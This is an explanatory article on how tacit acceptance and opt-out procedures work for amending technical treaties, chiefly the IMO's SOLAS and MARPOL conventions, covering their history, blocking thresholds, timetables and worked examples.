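# Tacit acceptance and opt-out amendment procedures in technical treaties

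## How a treaty changes, and how silence can count as consent

Tacit acceptance is a procedure for amending treaties in which a state agrees to a change by staying silent. A committee or conference of states settles the text of an amendment and sets a deadline for objections. Unless enough states object by then, the amendment counts as accepted and takes effect some months later. Even if too few states object to block the amendment, those that objected in time are usually not bound by it, which lawyers call opting out.

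Governments use the procedure mostly for detailed technical rules, which tend to go out of date faster than states can ratify new ones. Marciniak, a lawyer at Poland's foreign ministry, dates its first appearance in a multilateral treaty to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation (*Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, 2022, in Polish). The procedure later appeared in treaties on health, telecommunications, chemical weapons and the trade in endangered species. There is no standard version, and the details differ even between treaties of the same organisation.

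These procedures are used most extensively in shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping; until 1982 it was called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO). According to IMO's *Conventions*, an overview of its treaty work, the agency is responsible for more than 50 conventions and agreements. Among these, SOLAS, the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974), covers ship safety and replaced earlier versions of 1914, 1929, 1948 and 1960. MARPOL, adopted in 1973 and modified in 1978, covers pollution from ships. Each has a short set of articles and much longer technical annexes, which contain detailed standards, such as those in SOLAS on fire protection, lifeboats and radio equipment. Article I of SOLAS makes the annex an integral part of the treaty, so its rules are as binding as the articles. The IMO's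 Maritime Safety Committee (MSC) adopts amendments to SOLAS, and its Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC) adopts those to MARPOL.

These treaties place duties on states, which pass them on to the ships they register. The state that registers a ship, and whose law applies to it, is called its flag state. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, explains that each state sets its own conditions for registering ships and then has, with some exceptions, exclusive jurisdiction over them. The IMO has no enforcement power, so a state with a large register matters far more to a shipping rule than a state with a small one. The treaties allow for this by counting gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. SOLAS, for example, could enter into force only after at least 25 states had joined whose merchant fleets together made up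 half of the world's gross tonnage.

### From an adopted text to a binding rule

The general law on making and changing treaties is itself in a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Both halves of the definition matter. A state that has ratified a treaty still waiting for its twenty-fifth member has consented, but it is not yet a party. Nor does membership of an organisation make a state party to the organisation's treaties: a government can sit in the IMO and stay out of any given IMO convention. (SOLAS calls its parties "Contracting Governments"; the meaning here is the same.)

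An amendment passes three points on its way to becoming law.

The first step is adoption, in which a committee or conference settles the wording by vote or consensus. Adoption binds nobody, however large the majority. Governments reported to have "adopted" a rule have only finished drafting it.

Acceptance is the consent of the states that an amendment will bind. Under an explicit acceptance rule, each state accepts by sending a formal notice, and the amendment cannot take effect until a set number of notices has arrived. Under tacit acceptance, silence until a set date, called the deemed acceptance date, counts as consent.

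Entry into force is the day the rule becomes binding. It normally comes a fixed period after acceptance, which gives governments time to change their laws and shipowners time to buy equipment.

At its ninety-sixth session, in 2016, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a set of SOLAS amendments. Its resolution, which the UK government (2020) later published, set 1 July 2019 as the deemed acceptance date unless more than one third of the parties objected first. SOLAS adds six months between acceptance and entry into force, so the amendments were due to enter into force on 1 January 2020. An earlier change to an appendix of MARPOL's Annex V, on ships' garbage, had a deemed acceptance date of 1 February 2005. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records that parties did not raise the objections needed to block it. The change entered into force on 1 August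 2005 without any party having to ratify it.

### The default rule

If a treaty has no amendment clause, Articles 39 and 40 of the Vienna Convention apply. Article 39 allows the parties to amend the treaty by agreement. That agreement is much like a new treaty, because the ordinary rules on how states conclude treaties and consent to them apply to it. Article 40 adds protections for treaties with many parties. Every contracting state must receive notice of the proposal and may take part in deciding what to do about it and in negotiating the text. Any state with a right to join the original treaty may also join the amended one.

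Under Article 40(4), an amending agreement does not bind an existing party that does not join it. If seven of ten parties ratify a change, the new rule applies among those seven. The old rule still applies among the other three, and between them and the seven. A state that joins the treaty afterwards is bound by the amended text unless it says otherwise, but it too applies the old text in its dealings with the three.

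Under the default rule, a government that stays silent on an amendment is never bound by it and does not have to explain why.

Both articles, however, apply only if the treaty does not provide otherwise. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, intended this. It knew that existing treaties already contained amendment clauses of varying complexity, and Marciniak recounts that it chose to write down only the basic rules. States that want a faster procedure can write one into their treaty.

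### Three families of simplified amendment

Marciniak, following Hathaway, Sanghvi and Solow's *Tacit Amendments* (Yale Law School, 2011), divides these amendment procedures into three groups. In all three, a body set up by the treaty can change some of the treaty's terms without a new round of ratification. The groups differ in what happens to a state that does not want the change.

In the first family, the body acts only with everyone's agreement, so any one state can block a change for all of them. The examples come from arms control. They are the commission under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 and the one under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which may settle minor administrative or technical matters. This procedure reduces paperwork, but every state must still be persuaded to agree.

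In the second family, the body can adopt a change without unanimity, but each state has the right to opt out. This means no state can block a change for the others or have one imposed on it. Tacit acceptance procedures with an opt-out generally belong to this family, and Marciniak places the IMO's treaties in it.

In the third family, a majority decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it. The best-known case is the "adjustment" under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An adjustment can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls. UNEP's *Article 2*, the UN Environment Programme's copy of the original provision, requires that parties receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting. They must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only if that fails. In the 1987 version,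 the vote needed two thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The London Amendment of 1990, also in UNEP's collection, replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. An adopted adjustment is "binding on all Parties" and normally enters into force six months after the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records, has circulated it.

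Adjustments can tighten a rule or loosen it. In 1995 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol used one to lower a figure in the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant chemicals, from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent. In November 2018, in Quito, the parties adopted another that allowed a few remaining uses of the same chemicals, including solvents for rocket engines and sprays for treating burns. The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), went out on 21 December and gave 21 June 2019 as the date of entry into force. It included no acceptance date and no period for objections, because an adjustment needs no further acceptance once the parties have adopted it.

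### What an objection does

An objection is a party's formal notice, within the time allowed, that it does not accept an amendment. Under a clause of the SOLAS type, an objection has two separate effects. It exempts the objector from the amendment if it enters into force for the others, and it counts towards a blocking threshold, the number or weight of objections that stops the amendment for everybody. The text of SOLAS Article VIII that i-law reproduces provides for both. If objections reach the threshold, the amendment fails; otherwise it enters into force for all parties "except those which have objected" and have not since withdrawn their objections.

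If a treaty has ten parties and objections from more than one third of them block an amendment, four parties must object to block it, because a third of ten is just over three.

| Parties that object | Does the amendment enter into force? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | All ten |
| 1 | Yes | The nine that stayed silent |
| 3 | Yes | The seven that stayed silent |
| 4 | No | Nobody |

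If three states object, they are exempt and the rule still applies to the other seven. If a fourth objects, the amendment fails, and the six silent parties lose a rule they may well have wanted. The fourth state may have wanted only its own exemption, but it cannot ask for that alone, because every objection also counts toward blocking the amendment. Conversely, a state that objects in order to block an amendment gets only an exemption if no other state joins it.

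A treaty could include either the blocking threshold or the exemption without the other. If it had no blocking threshold, nine of the ten parties could object and the amendment would still bind the tenth. One to three objections would have no effect in a treaty without the exemption, as with the Montreal adjustments. Many shipping clauses also have a second threshold based on fleet tonnage. If one of the ten parties registered half of the world's gross tonnage, its objection alone would be enough to block the amendment.

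Suppose that three of the same ten states support an amendment, one opposes it, and six are not paying attention. Under explicit acceptance with a two-thirds requirement, the amendment needs seven notices of acceptance, gets three, and fails. Under tacit acceptance, it receives only one of the four objections needed to block it, and it binds the nine states that did not object. The governments' views are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the six states' silence counts against the amendment under the first procedure and as acceptance under the second.

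An opt-out differs from a reservation in timing and scope. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or modifies part of a treaty for itself, and under the Vienna Convention a state makes it when joining the treaty. An objection under a tacit acceptance clause comes later and concerns one amendment. An opt-out also differs from an exit, because the objecting state declines a new duty rather than leaving one it already had. Some writers call the procedure "contracting out", a term Marciniak thinks poorly chosen because the time for objecting ends before the amendment enters into force.

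### Why silence can bind

A state can be bound by an amendment it never responded to because, on joining the treaty, it agreed to an amendment clause under which silence counts as acceptance. It can still refuse each later change. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention lists signature, ratification and the other usual forms of consent, then allows "any other means if so agreed", which covers tacit acceptance clauses.

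The Convention relies on silence in several places. A state that has not objected to another state's reservation within twelve months of hearing about it normally counts as having accepted it. A party that wants to withdraw from a treaty must notify the others, and it may go ahead if none objects within a period that is normally at least three months. Under Article 35, however, a treaty can create an obligation for a non-party only if that state accepts it expressly and in writing. Silence can therefore impose a treaty duty only on a state that has agreed to the procedure.

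The consent is valid however little thought lies behind it. A ministry with two people covering all of shipping may let a deemed acceptance date pass without having read the amendment, and its silence has the same legal effect as that of a government that studied every line. Domestic law can complicate this, because a constitution may require parliament to approve a new obligation when the treaty procedure involves no act that parliament could approve. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may not plead its internal law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty, and it can dispute its consent for breach of that law only where the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. In practice, a state that needs parliamentary approval has to obtain it before the deemed acceptance date, or object to gain time.

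Lawyers still disagree about whether a tacitly accepted amendment is a small treaty among the parties or a decision of the organisation whose committee adopted it, and Marciniak treats the question as open. If it is a treaty, each silent party consents afresh to every amendment. If it is a decision, each party consented once, when it joined, and its right to object limits what the committee may impose on it. The two views lead to the same result for a SOLAS amendment, but only the second can explain why a state that votes against a Montreal adjustment must still comply.

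## Why amendments that needed ratification stalled at the IMO

Most early shipping treaties required explicit acceptance of amendments, usually by two thirds of the parties. The old rule stayed in force for everyone until the required number had given notice of acceptance.

Before sending its notice, a government had to take the amendment through its domestic procedures. According to the Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers, these can involve several formal steps and several authorities, and take years. CMI (2026) adds that most treaties can be amended only by the procedure used to create them.

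### The record from 1962 to 1973

The 1960 version of SOLAS entered into force in 1965. IMO lists amendments to it in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. The Assembly of IMCO, as the IMO was then called, adopted these amendments, and governments did not reject them, but too few ever sent in their acceptances for any to take effect. In November 1973 the Assembly recorded its "concern" that none had come into force (IMCO, *International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*, 1973).

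Amendments to pollution rules stalled too. On 15 October 1971, governments adopted amendments to the 1954 oil pollution convention that dealt with ships' tanks. More than half a century later, i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* still lists them as "not yet in force".

According to IMCO's own committees, only one of the seven groups of technical amendments to its conventions adopted between 1962 and 1973 had entered into force. Marciniak takes this figure from a 1977 article by Adede on IMCO's amendment procedures. It counts groups of amendments across several conventions, so it does not correspond exactly to the six SOLAS dates.

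### A target that moves

Slow ministries were only part of the trouble. The two-thirds rule also became harder to meet as a treaty gained parties.

Suppose a treaty enters into force once 15 states have joined, and amendments need acceptance by two thirds of the parties. If the treaty has 30 parties by the time its first amendment is ready, the amendment already needs 20 acceptances, five more than the treaty itself did. Suppose also that three more states join each year, and that the parties, old and new together, send in four acceptances a year.

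| Years after adoption | Parties | Acceptances needed | Acceptances received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If the treaty had stayed at 30 parties, the amendment would have reached its target in five years, but growth doubles the wait to ten. At two acceptances a year, the amendment would never get there, because the target would also rise by two a year. A state that accepts the amendment as it joins helps slightly, since it adds one acceptance and raises the target by only two thirds of one. A state that joins without accepting the amendment raises the target by the same amount and adds no acceptance. Under this rule, a treaty becomes harder to keep up to date as it attracts more members.

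Other agencies met similar delays. In November 1979 the conference of the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, approved a revised convention on plant protection and urged the parties to accept it as soon as possible. 55 of the 82 parties had to accept it. About two years later, a United Nations survey of treaty-making counted 19 acceptances. Explicit acceptance could work on a smaller scale. The first amendments to the FAO's regional plant protection agreement for South-East Asia and the Pacific, made in 1967, took effect after 21 months. But a further amendment to that agreement, from June 1979, had still not taken effect at the time of the survey.

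### How IMCO found a way round

The IMCO Assembly took up the problem in resolution A.249(VII) (IMCO, 1971), adopted on the same day as the amendments on tanks. It wanted an amendment procedure better suited to the pace of technological and social change. It asked the Legal Committee and the Maritime Safety Committee for draft proposals before its next session, two years later. Meanwhile, the Secretary-General was to ask governments what difficulties they had met in accepting conventions and amendments.

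According to Marciniak, the committees worked on how to bring technical amendments into force sooner and which body should negotiate them. To speed up entry into force, they favoured adding new clauses to individual conventions. Amending IMCO's founding convention instead would have required acceptance by two thirds of the members, through the same procedure that was failing.

The committees took no firm position on which body should adopt amendments. IMCO could draft and adopt them itself, or it could draft them and leave a conference of the parties to adopt them. Alternatively, each conference that negotiated a convention could settle the matter in the convention's text. The committees thought a single standard clause for all conventions was neither possible nor sensible, so they offered models.

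Negotiators were already writing such clauses while the committees deliberated. The first two appeared in 1972, in the conventions on preventing collisions at sea and on safe containers. MARPOL followed in 1973, along with a protocol on intervening at sea against pollution by substances other than oil. When the Assembly adopted resolution A.293(VIII) on 20 November 1973, it had four new amendment procedures to consider (IMCO, 1973). It left the choice of procedure to each future conference and told the Secretary-General to give the committees' results to all of these conferences.

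This did not help SOLAS 1960, whose stalled amendments still needed more acceptances. Three days later the Assembly decided to replace the convention. It called a conference for October 1974 to write a new one that would keep most of the technical provisions, absorb the amendments already adopted and contain a faster amendment procedure. A new convention also had a fixed threshold for entry into force, since SOLAS 1974 needed 25 states and that number did not rise as more joined.

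### Doubts about the new procedure

Delegates in these debates broadly agreed that amendments to a convention's articles, which contain its basic terms, should still require explicit acceptance. This remains the rule under SOLAS and MARPOL, where an amendment to an article needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Some delegates thought that certain changes to technical annexes should also require explicit acceptance, and governments revived this argument in 2025 over a carbon price for ships.

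Another worry was that states might miss the deadline and become bound by a new rule before they had finished their domestic procedures or changed their laws to match. Marciniak, again citing Adede, notes that developing countries were particularly at risk. Some states also could not follow the drafting as committee members, because the Maritime Safety Committee, which would do much of the work, was not yet open to every IMCO member. IMCO adopted amendments to its founding convention in October 1974 to open the committee to all members.

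The worry was reasonable, since explicit acceptance did protect governments that were short of staff. But governments that wanted the new rule and had done the paperwork could not bring it into force without the others.

### The IMO's founding convention as a comparison

The IMO never extended tacit acceptance to the 1948 convention that created it. The convention's amendment article, reproduced in i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81*, requires that two thirds of the Assembly adopt an amendment and that two thirds of the members then accept it. Twelve months after that acceptance, the amendment enters into force for all members, including those that never accepted it. Members cannot opt out, but one that objects may leave the organisation if it gives notice within the first 60 days of the twelve months.

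At first the procedure worked fairly well. IMCO's *Amendments to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1964) enlarged the Council, which supervises the organisation's work between Assemblies. IMCO's *Amendment to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1965) enlarged the Maritime Safety Committee. Each took about three years to enter into force, whereas the SOLAS amendments stalled in the same decade.

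Later amendments took longer. The table draws on the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the title and substantive provisions of the Convention* for the 1975 amendments; FCDO (1986), from the British foreign ministry's treaty series, for the 1977 amendments; and Cyprus Shipping News' *IMO Council set to expand under approved amendments* (2021) for the size of the Council.

| Adopted | Main change | In force | Wait |
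|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Council enlarged to 18 | October 1967 | 3 years |
| 1965 | Maritime Safety Committee enlarged | November 1968 | 3 years |
| 1975 | Organisation's name and other provisions | May 1982 | 6½ years |
| 1977 | Committee structure | November 1984 | 7 years |
| 1991 | Facilitation Committee written into the convention | December 2008 | 17 years |
| 1993 | Council enlarged to 40 | November 2002 | 9 years |
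| 2021 | Council to grow to 52 | Pending | Over 4 years so far |

The 1993 amendments took effect six years before those of 1991, although both went through the same article and largely the same membership. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* and its companion list for 1993, Papua New Guinea sent the 107th and last acceptance the 1993 amendments needed on 7 November 2001, when fewer than 60 states had accepted those of 1991. The 1993 amendments took effect exactly twelve months later. By the time the 1991 amendments had enough acceptances, the number required had risen to 112, which they reached when Yemen accepted them on 7 December 2007.

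The most likely reason for the gap is that governments cared more about the 1993 amendments than the 1991 ones. The 1993 amendments enlarged the Council, which gave more governments a chance of a seat, while the 1991 amendments gave a committee on port formalities a firmer legal footing. Germany accepted the 1993 amendments in March 1995 and the 1991 amendments in June 2007. Argentina and Nigeria also accepted the two sets more than a decade apart. Not every state followed this pattern. Britain, China and the United States each accepted both sets on a single day. Norway accepted the 1991 amendments within a year but is not listed among the states that accepted the 1993 amendments before they took effect.

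The 2021 amendments would add another 12 seats to the Council, but even this attractive change has not drawn enough acceptances. According to IMO, they need 117 from its 175 members, and one more member would raise the threshold to 118. The Assembly urged governments to accept in time to meet IMO's goal of entry into force by 2025. The UN Treaty Collection lists 35 acceptances, the latest from Oman on 1 December 2025, which leaves the amendments 82 short. Overheid.nl's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed the same 35 in June 2026, and i-law still listed the amendments as not in force in July. The 1993 amendments had nearly 50 acceptances at the end of their fourth year, compared with 35 for the 2021 amendments.

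### Procedure or subject matter?

According to the IMO, tacitly accepted amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The 1991 amendments took 17 years, but that difference cannot be credited entirely to the procedure. Amendments to the founding convention redistribute seats and powers, unlike technical rules such as those on fire pumps. The difference in waiting time between the 1991 and 1993 amendments shows how far the wait can vary with the subject, even under the same procedure. The IMO also could not simply move Council reform to a tacit procedure with an opt-out, because the Council cannot have 40 members for some states and 52 for others.

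SOLAS amendments began to take effect quickly after the 1974 convention replaced the 1960 one, while amendments to the IMO's founding convention slowed down. This contrast helps rule out the explanation that governments had simply become better at handling treaties, which should have sped up amendments to both conventions.

Comparing amendments to a single treaty comes closer to isolating the effect of the procedure. The Facilitation Convention of 1965 deals with the paperwork of ships in port. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists June 1984 as the date when the 1973 amendments to the convention itself entered into force. The annex now has a tacit procedure, and annex amendments of 1987, 1990, 1992 and 1993 each took effect within two years. Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect, because the slow amendments changed the convention itself while the quick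 ones changed technical details.

The 1972 convention on safe containers is a better test because its whole subject is technical. Article X allows its annexes to be amended by tacit acceptance, but in November 1993 the IMO Assembly adopted a set of amendments under Article IX, the general article, which requires formal acceptances. i-law's *1993 Amendments to the International Convention for Safe Containers, 1972* lists them as not yet in force.

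## The tacit acceptance clause in SOLAS and MARPOL, step by step

MARPOL's amendment procedure is in Article 16, and SOLAS's is in Article VIII. The full texts are in i-law's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973* and i-law's *2003 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. The two procedures have nearly the same steps but differ in their waiting periods and in the options open to a party reluctant to accept an amendment.

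### From proposal to entry into force

A party that wants an amendment submits the proposed text to the IMO. The Secretary-General circulates it to all IMO members and all parties at least six months before a committee considers it. Under SOLAS, this is the Maritime Safety Committee. MARPOL refers only to an "appropriate body", which in practice is the Marine Environment Protection Committee.

Every party may take part in the committee's work on the amendment, even if it is not an IMO member. SOLAS calls the committee in this form the "expanded" Maritime Safety Committee. Adoption requires two thirds of the parties present and voting, and IMO members that have not joined the treaty have no vote. Marciniak notes that the parties can therefore reach a different result from the committee that prepared the text, which ordinarily decides by simple majority.

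SOLAS also requires at least one third of the parties to be present, while MARPOL's article sets no quorum. If SOLAS had 150 parties, 50 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 34 votes would be enough. In theory, fewer than a quarter of the parties could therefore adopt an amendment for all of them. Actual attendance is much higher. When the expanded committee adopted a set of SOLAS amendments in June 2013, IMO's *MSC 92/26* recorded 111 parties present and a unanimous decision.

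The Secretary-General then sends the adopted text to the parties, and the waiting period begins. Under SOLAS it lasts two years, but when the parties adopt the amendment they can set a different period of at least one year by a separate two-thirds majority. MARPOL has no default period, so the committee sets one of at least ten months. Unless objections reach the blocking threshold, the amendment counts as accepted when the period ends, and it enters into force six months later.

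| Stage | SOLAS | MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation before the committee considers the text | At least 6 months | At least 6 months |
| Waiting period | 2 years, or a chosen period of at least 1 year | At least 10 months |
| From acceptance to entry into force | 6 months | 6 months |
| Shortest time from adoption to entry into force | About 18 months | About 16 months |
| Shortest time from circulation to entry into force | About 24 months | About 22 months |

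The SOLAS minimum is approximate because the waiting period starts when the Secretary-General sends out the text, slightly after the vote. Unless the parties shorten this period, a SOLAS amendment takes about 30 months from adoption to enter into force.

Both treaties also allow a conference of the parties to adopt amendments, if one party asks for a conference and at least a third of the parties agree to hold one. The same rules on acceptance apply "unless the Conference decides otherwise", so a conference has more freedom over the timetable than a committee.

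### A MARPOL amendment from 2024

On 4 October 2024 the Marine Environment Protection Committee designated the Canadian Arctic and the Norwegian Sea as emission control areas, where ships must meet stricter limits on air pollution. The draft must have reached the parties by about the start of April to satisfy the six-month rule. IMO's *Resolution MEPC.392(82)* (2024) set 1 September 2025, almost eleven months after adoption, as the date the amendment would be deemed accepted, and 1 March 2026, just under 17 months after adoption, as the date it would enter into force.

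The committee set the shortest timetable allowed for its next designation, which covers the North-East Atlantic. It adopted resolution MEPC.407(84) on 1 May 2026. The deemed acceptance date is 1 March 2027, and entry into force is due on 1 September 2027, exactly 16 months after adoption. Parties could still object in December 2026.

Shipowners may have to act well before either date. The tightest limits on nitrogen oxides apply only to newer ships, and each amendment defines which ships count as new. For the Norwegian Sea, they are mainly ships ordered on or after 1 March 2026, the day the rule took effect. For the Canadian Arctic, they are ships constructed on or after 1 January 2025, eight months before the deemed acceptance date. An owner who started building a ship for Arctic service early in 2025 had to choose its engines while the parties could still have blocked the rule. Under both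 treaties, an amendment on a ship's structure applies only to ships ordered or begun after it enters into force, unless the amendment provides otherwise.

### What a single party can do

Under either treaty, a party can exempt itself from an amendment by objecting in writing during the waiting period. MARPOL adds that the objector counts as a non-party only for that amendment, so the rest of the treaty still applies to it.

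Under SOLAS, a government can withdraw its objection to an amendment and become bound by it without a new ratification. MARPOL's amendment article has no comparable wording on withdrawal.

A party to MARPOL can also stay out of an annex amendment by making an express approval declaration, which notifies the Secretary-General that the amendment will bind that party only once the party has expressly approved it. It can do this at any time before the amendment enters into force, which is at least six months after the deadline for objections that count towards blocking the amendment. For the Norwegian Sea amendment, those objections had to arrive before 1 September 2025, but a party could make the declaration until the end of February 2026.

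The declaration suits a government that supports a rule but needs a vote in parliament first. Article 16 lists it separately from an objection, so on a plain reading it does not help block the amendment for others. It has no expiry date, so a party that never approves the amendment stays outside it indefinitely, with the same practical result as an objection.

SOLAS offers a temporary exemption instead. Before an amendment enters into force, a party may give notice that it will not apply the amendment for up to a year. Two thirds of the parties present and voting can allow a longer period when they adopt the amendment. During the exemption, other parties must still recognise the certificates of that state's ships. They need not recognise the certificates of an objector's ships on the matters the amendment covers, which can cause trouble in foreign ports. The exemption is therefore safer for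 a government that only needs more time, but the government must be ready to apply the amendment when the exemption ends.

### What still requires explicit acceptance

The two-thirds rule for amending SOLAS's articles also covers chapter I of the annex, which contains the general rules on surveying ships and issuing their certificates. A change enters into force six months after enough parties have accepted it, but only for those parties. It binds any other party six months after that party sends its acceptance. IMO guidance on drafting SOLAS amendments therefore sets these provisions apart from the rest of the annex.

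MARPOL applies explicit acceptance to its articles, its protocol on arbitration and any new annex. Its test is harder to meet than that of SOLAS because the two thirds of parties that accept must also together have at least half of the world's gross tonnage. A few states with very large registers can therefore hold up a change that most parties have accepted.

The committee can also require explicit acceptance for an ordinary amendment to a MARPOL annex, but it must decide this when it adopts the amendment. The same double test then applies. If it had done so for the Norwegian Sea, the rule would have had no fixed date of entry into force and would have bound only the states that had accepted it. SOLAS gives the Maritime Safety Committee no such choice. The MARPOL option was at issue in the 2025 argument over a carbon price for ships.

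States may join MARPOL without accepting Annex III, IV or V. When one of these annexes is amended, only the states bound by it count as parties, both in the two-thirds vote and in the tally of objections.

### The four-year cycle for SOLAS

SOLAS amendments now often take longer than the legal minimum of 18 months, because the Maritime Safety Committee has decided that most of them should enter into force together, once every four years. This is the committee's own working rule and does not appear in Article VIII.

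The committee first agreed on a four-year interval at its fifty-ninth session, then let the practice lapse. In June 2013 it decided to revive the practice, and IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) set out the details. The first common date was 1 January 2020, the second was 1 January 2024, and the next is in 2028. If the committee adopts an amendment less than 18 months before one of these dates, the amendment has to wait for the following one.

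An amendment adopted just before the cut-off of 1 July 2018 could therefore take effect in 18 months, while one adopted just after it could not take effect for five and a half years. If adoptions were spread evenly over the cycle, the average delay would be three and a half years. Trivial changes are subject to the same delay as important ones. In June 2019, for example, the committee added a footnote to the forms that list a ship's equipment, and the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *SC No. 5 of 2022* (2022) lists the footnote as entering into force on 1 January 2024.

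IMO had struggled to speed up its amendments, but its 2013 decision to slow them down came out of a discussion about drafting. According to IMO, a working group had found problems with how amendments defined the ships they covered, including the use of "all ships" in different chapters. The group had also looked at problems with publishing SOLAS and the authentic text of its amendments. These problems get worse when new rules arrive every few months, because surveyors and crews must work out which version applies to which ship.

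The industry has reasons to prefer slower change, although the committee's account of the decision does not mention lobbying by shipowners. With a common date, a shipyard can work to one set of rules for several years, and an owner can fit several pieces of new equipment during one stay in dry dock. Equipment makers and training schools also know when to expect demand. The industry guide *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025) gives 1 January 2028 as the next SOLAS date.

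The guidance allows faster action in exceptional circumstances. One is a serious accident or near miss where similar incidents are likely to affect much of the world fleet and the existing rules are inadequate. Another is a change in another body's rules that cannot wait for the next date. The cycle does not apply to codes that have their own schedules, such as those on dangerous goods and solid bulk cargoes.

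In practice the committee has been flexible. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026) lists 17 resolutions from 2022 to 2024 that took effect on 1 January 2026, halfway between two common dates. One contains guidelines on energy efficiency under MARPOL, so not all of them are SOLAS amendments. But IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* (2026) confirms that SOLAS rules on reporting lost containers entered into force that day, two years before the next common date.

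Individual governments can also recover some of the lost time by choosing to apply a rule before it enters into force. In May 2021 the committee adopted changes to the rules on lifesaving equipment that would not enter into force until January 2024. IMO's *Voluntary Early Implementation of the Amendments to the SOLAS Convention* (2021) covered their use in the meantime.

Other work now follows the calendar. *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*, by DNV, a company that surveys and certifies ships, gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for new standards on the ladders and other equipment that pilots use to board ships. The committee adopted these standards in June 2025. According to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024), it also plans to adopt a mandatory code for autonomous ships by 1 July 2030 so that the code can enter into force on 1 January 2032, after the 18 months that Article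 VIII requires.

MARPOL amendments are more frequent. i-law lists four sets for 2016, of which two took effect on 1 September 2017 and two on 1 March 2018.

### A version without an opt-out: the 1992 liability protocol

The IMO has also used tacit acceptance in a treaty that gives no exemption to states that object. Under the convention on civil liability for oil pollution, a tanker's owner must pay for pollution damage up to a fixed limit, and Article 15 of a 1992 protocol provides a procedure for changing those limits (IOPC Funds, *Text of Conventions*, 2025). As Marciniak points out, the limits are in the main body of the treaty, where SOLAS and MARPOL would require explicit acceptance of an amendment.

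This procedure is harder to start and takes longer. A proposal goes forward only if at least a quarter of the parties request it. The IMO's Legal Committee considers it at least six months after circulation, and all parties may take part. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, with at least half of all parties present. The parties then have 18 months to object, and the amendment is rejected if a quarter of them do. Otherwise, it enters into force after another 18 months, for a total of three years.

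Once in force, the amendment binds every party, including those that objected. A party that cannot accept the new limits has to leave the protocol. It must give notice at least six months before the amendment enters into force, and its departure takes effect on the same day as the amendment. The amendment enters into force 18 months after it is accepted, so a government has a year to decide once it learns of the acceptance.

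Uniform limits are probably worth this severity. Under the convention, a ship carries one certificate of insurance for its liability, and each party's courts must normally recognise judgments from the others. If each state could keep its old limit, the compensation available to victims would depend on which version of the treaty governed the spill.

The protocol makes up for the missing opt-out by restricting what the committee can do. At least five years must pass between one amendment's entry into force and consideration of the next. No limit may rise above its original amount plus 6 per cent a year, compounded from 15 January 1993, or above three times the original amount. The second cap becomes stricter after about 19 years. A state that joins can therefore work out the largest increase that could ever bind it through tacit acceptance, which it cannot do under the open-ended annexes of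 SOLAS and MARPOL.

The Legal Committee used the procedure to adopt amendments on 18 October 2000. They counted as accepted on 1 May 2002 and were due to enter into force on 1 November 2003. The amendments raised the maximum liability for the largest ships from 59.7 million to 89.77 million units of account, based on the International Monetary Fund's special drawing right. The other limits also rose by about 50 per cent. Growth of 6 per cent a year for seven years gives almost exactly that increase, so the committee appears to have taken the full amount allowed for the seven complete years up to January 2000.

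## How many objections block an amendment, and whose ships count

An amendment to the technical annexes of SOLAS or MARPOL fails if about a third of the parties object, regardless of how many ships they have. It also fails if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, even if fewer than a third of the parties object.

### A third of the parties

Blocking an amendment to SOLAS requires objections from "more than one-third" of the parties, according to the text that i-law reproduces. MARPOL requires objections from "not less than one-third", according to acts.co.za's *Article 16 amendments*. The two thresholds differ only when the number of parties is divisible by three, and then by one state.

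| Parties | Objections needed under SOLAS wording | Objections needed under MARPOL wording |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 38 | 37 |
| 113 | 38 | 38 |
| 114 | 39 | 38 |
| 168 | 57 | 56 |

SOLAS has 168 parties, so 57 of them must object to block an amendment.

For MARPOL, the total depends on the annex. The proposed carbon price would go into Annex VI, on air pollution, which a separate protocol added in 1997. Article 4 of that protocol follows the rule for MARPOL's other optional annexes, so only states bound by Annex VI count. The article is printed in Tractatenblad (1999), the Dutch government's treaty series.

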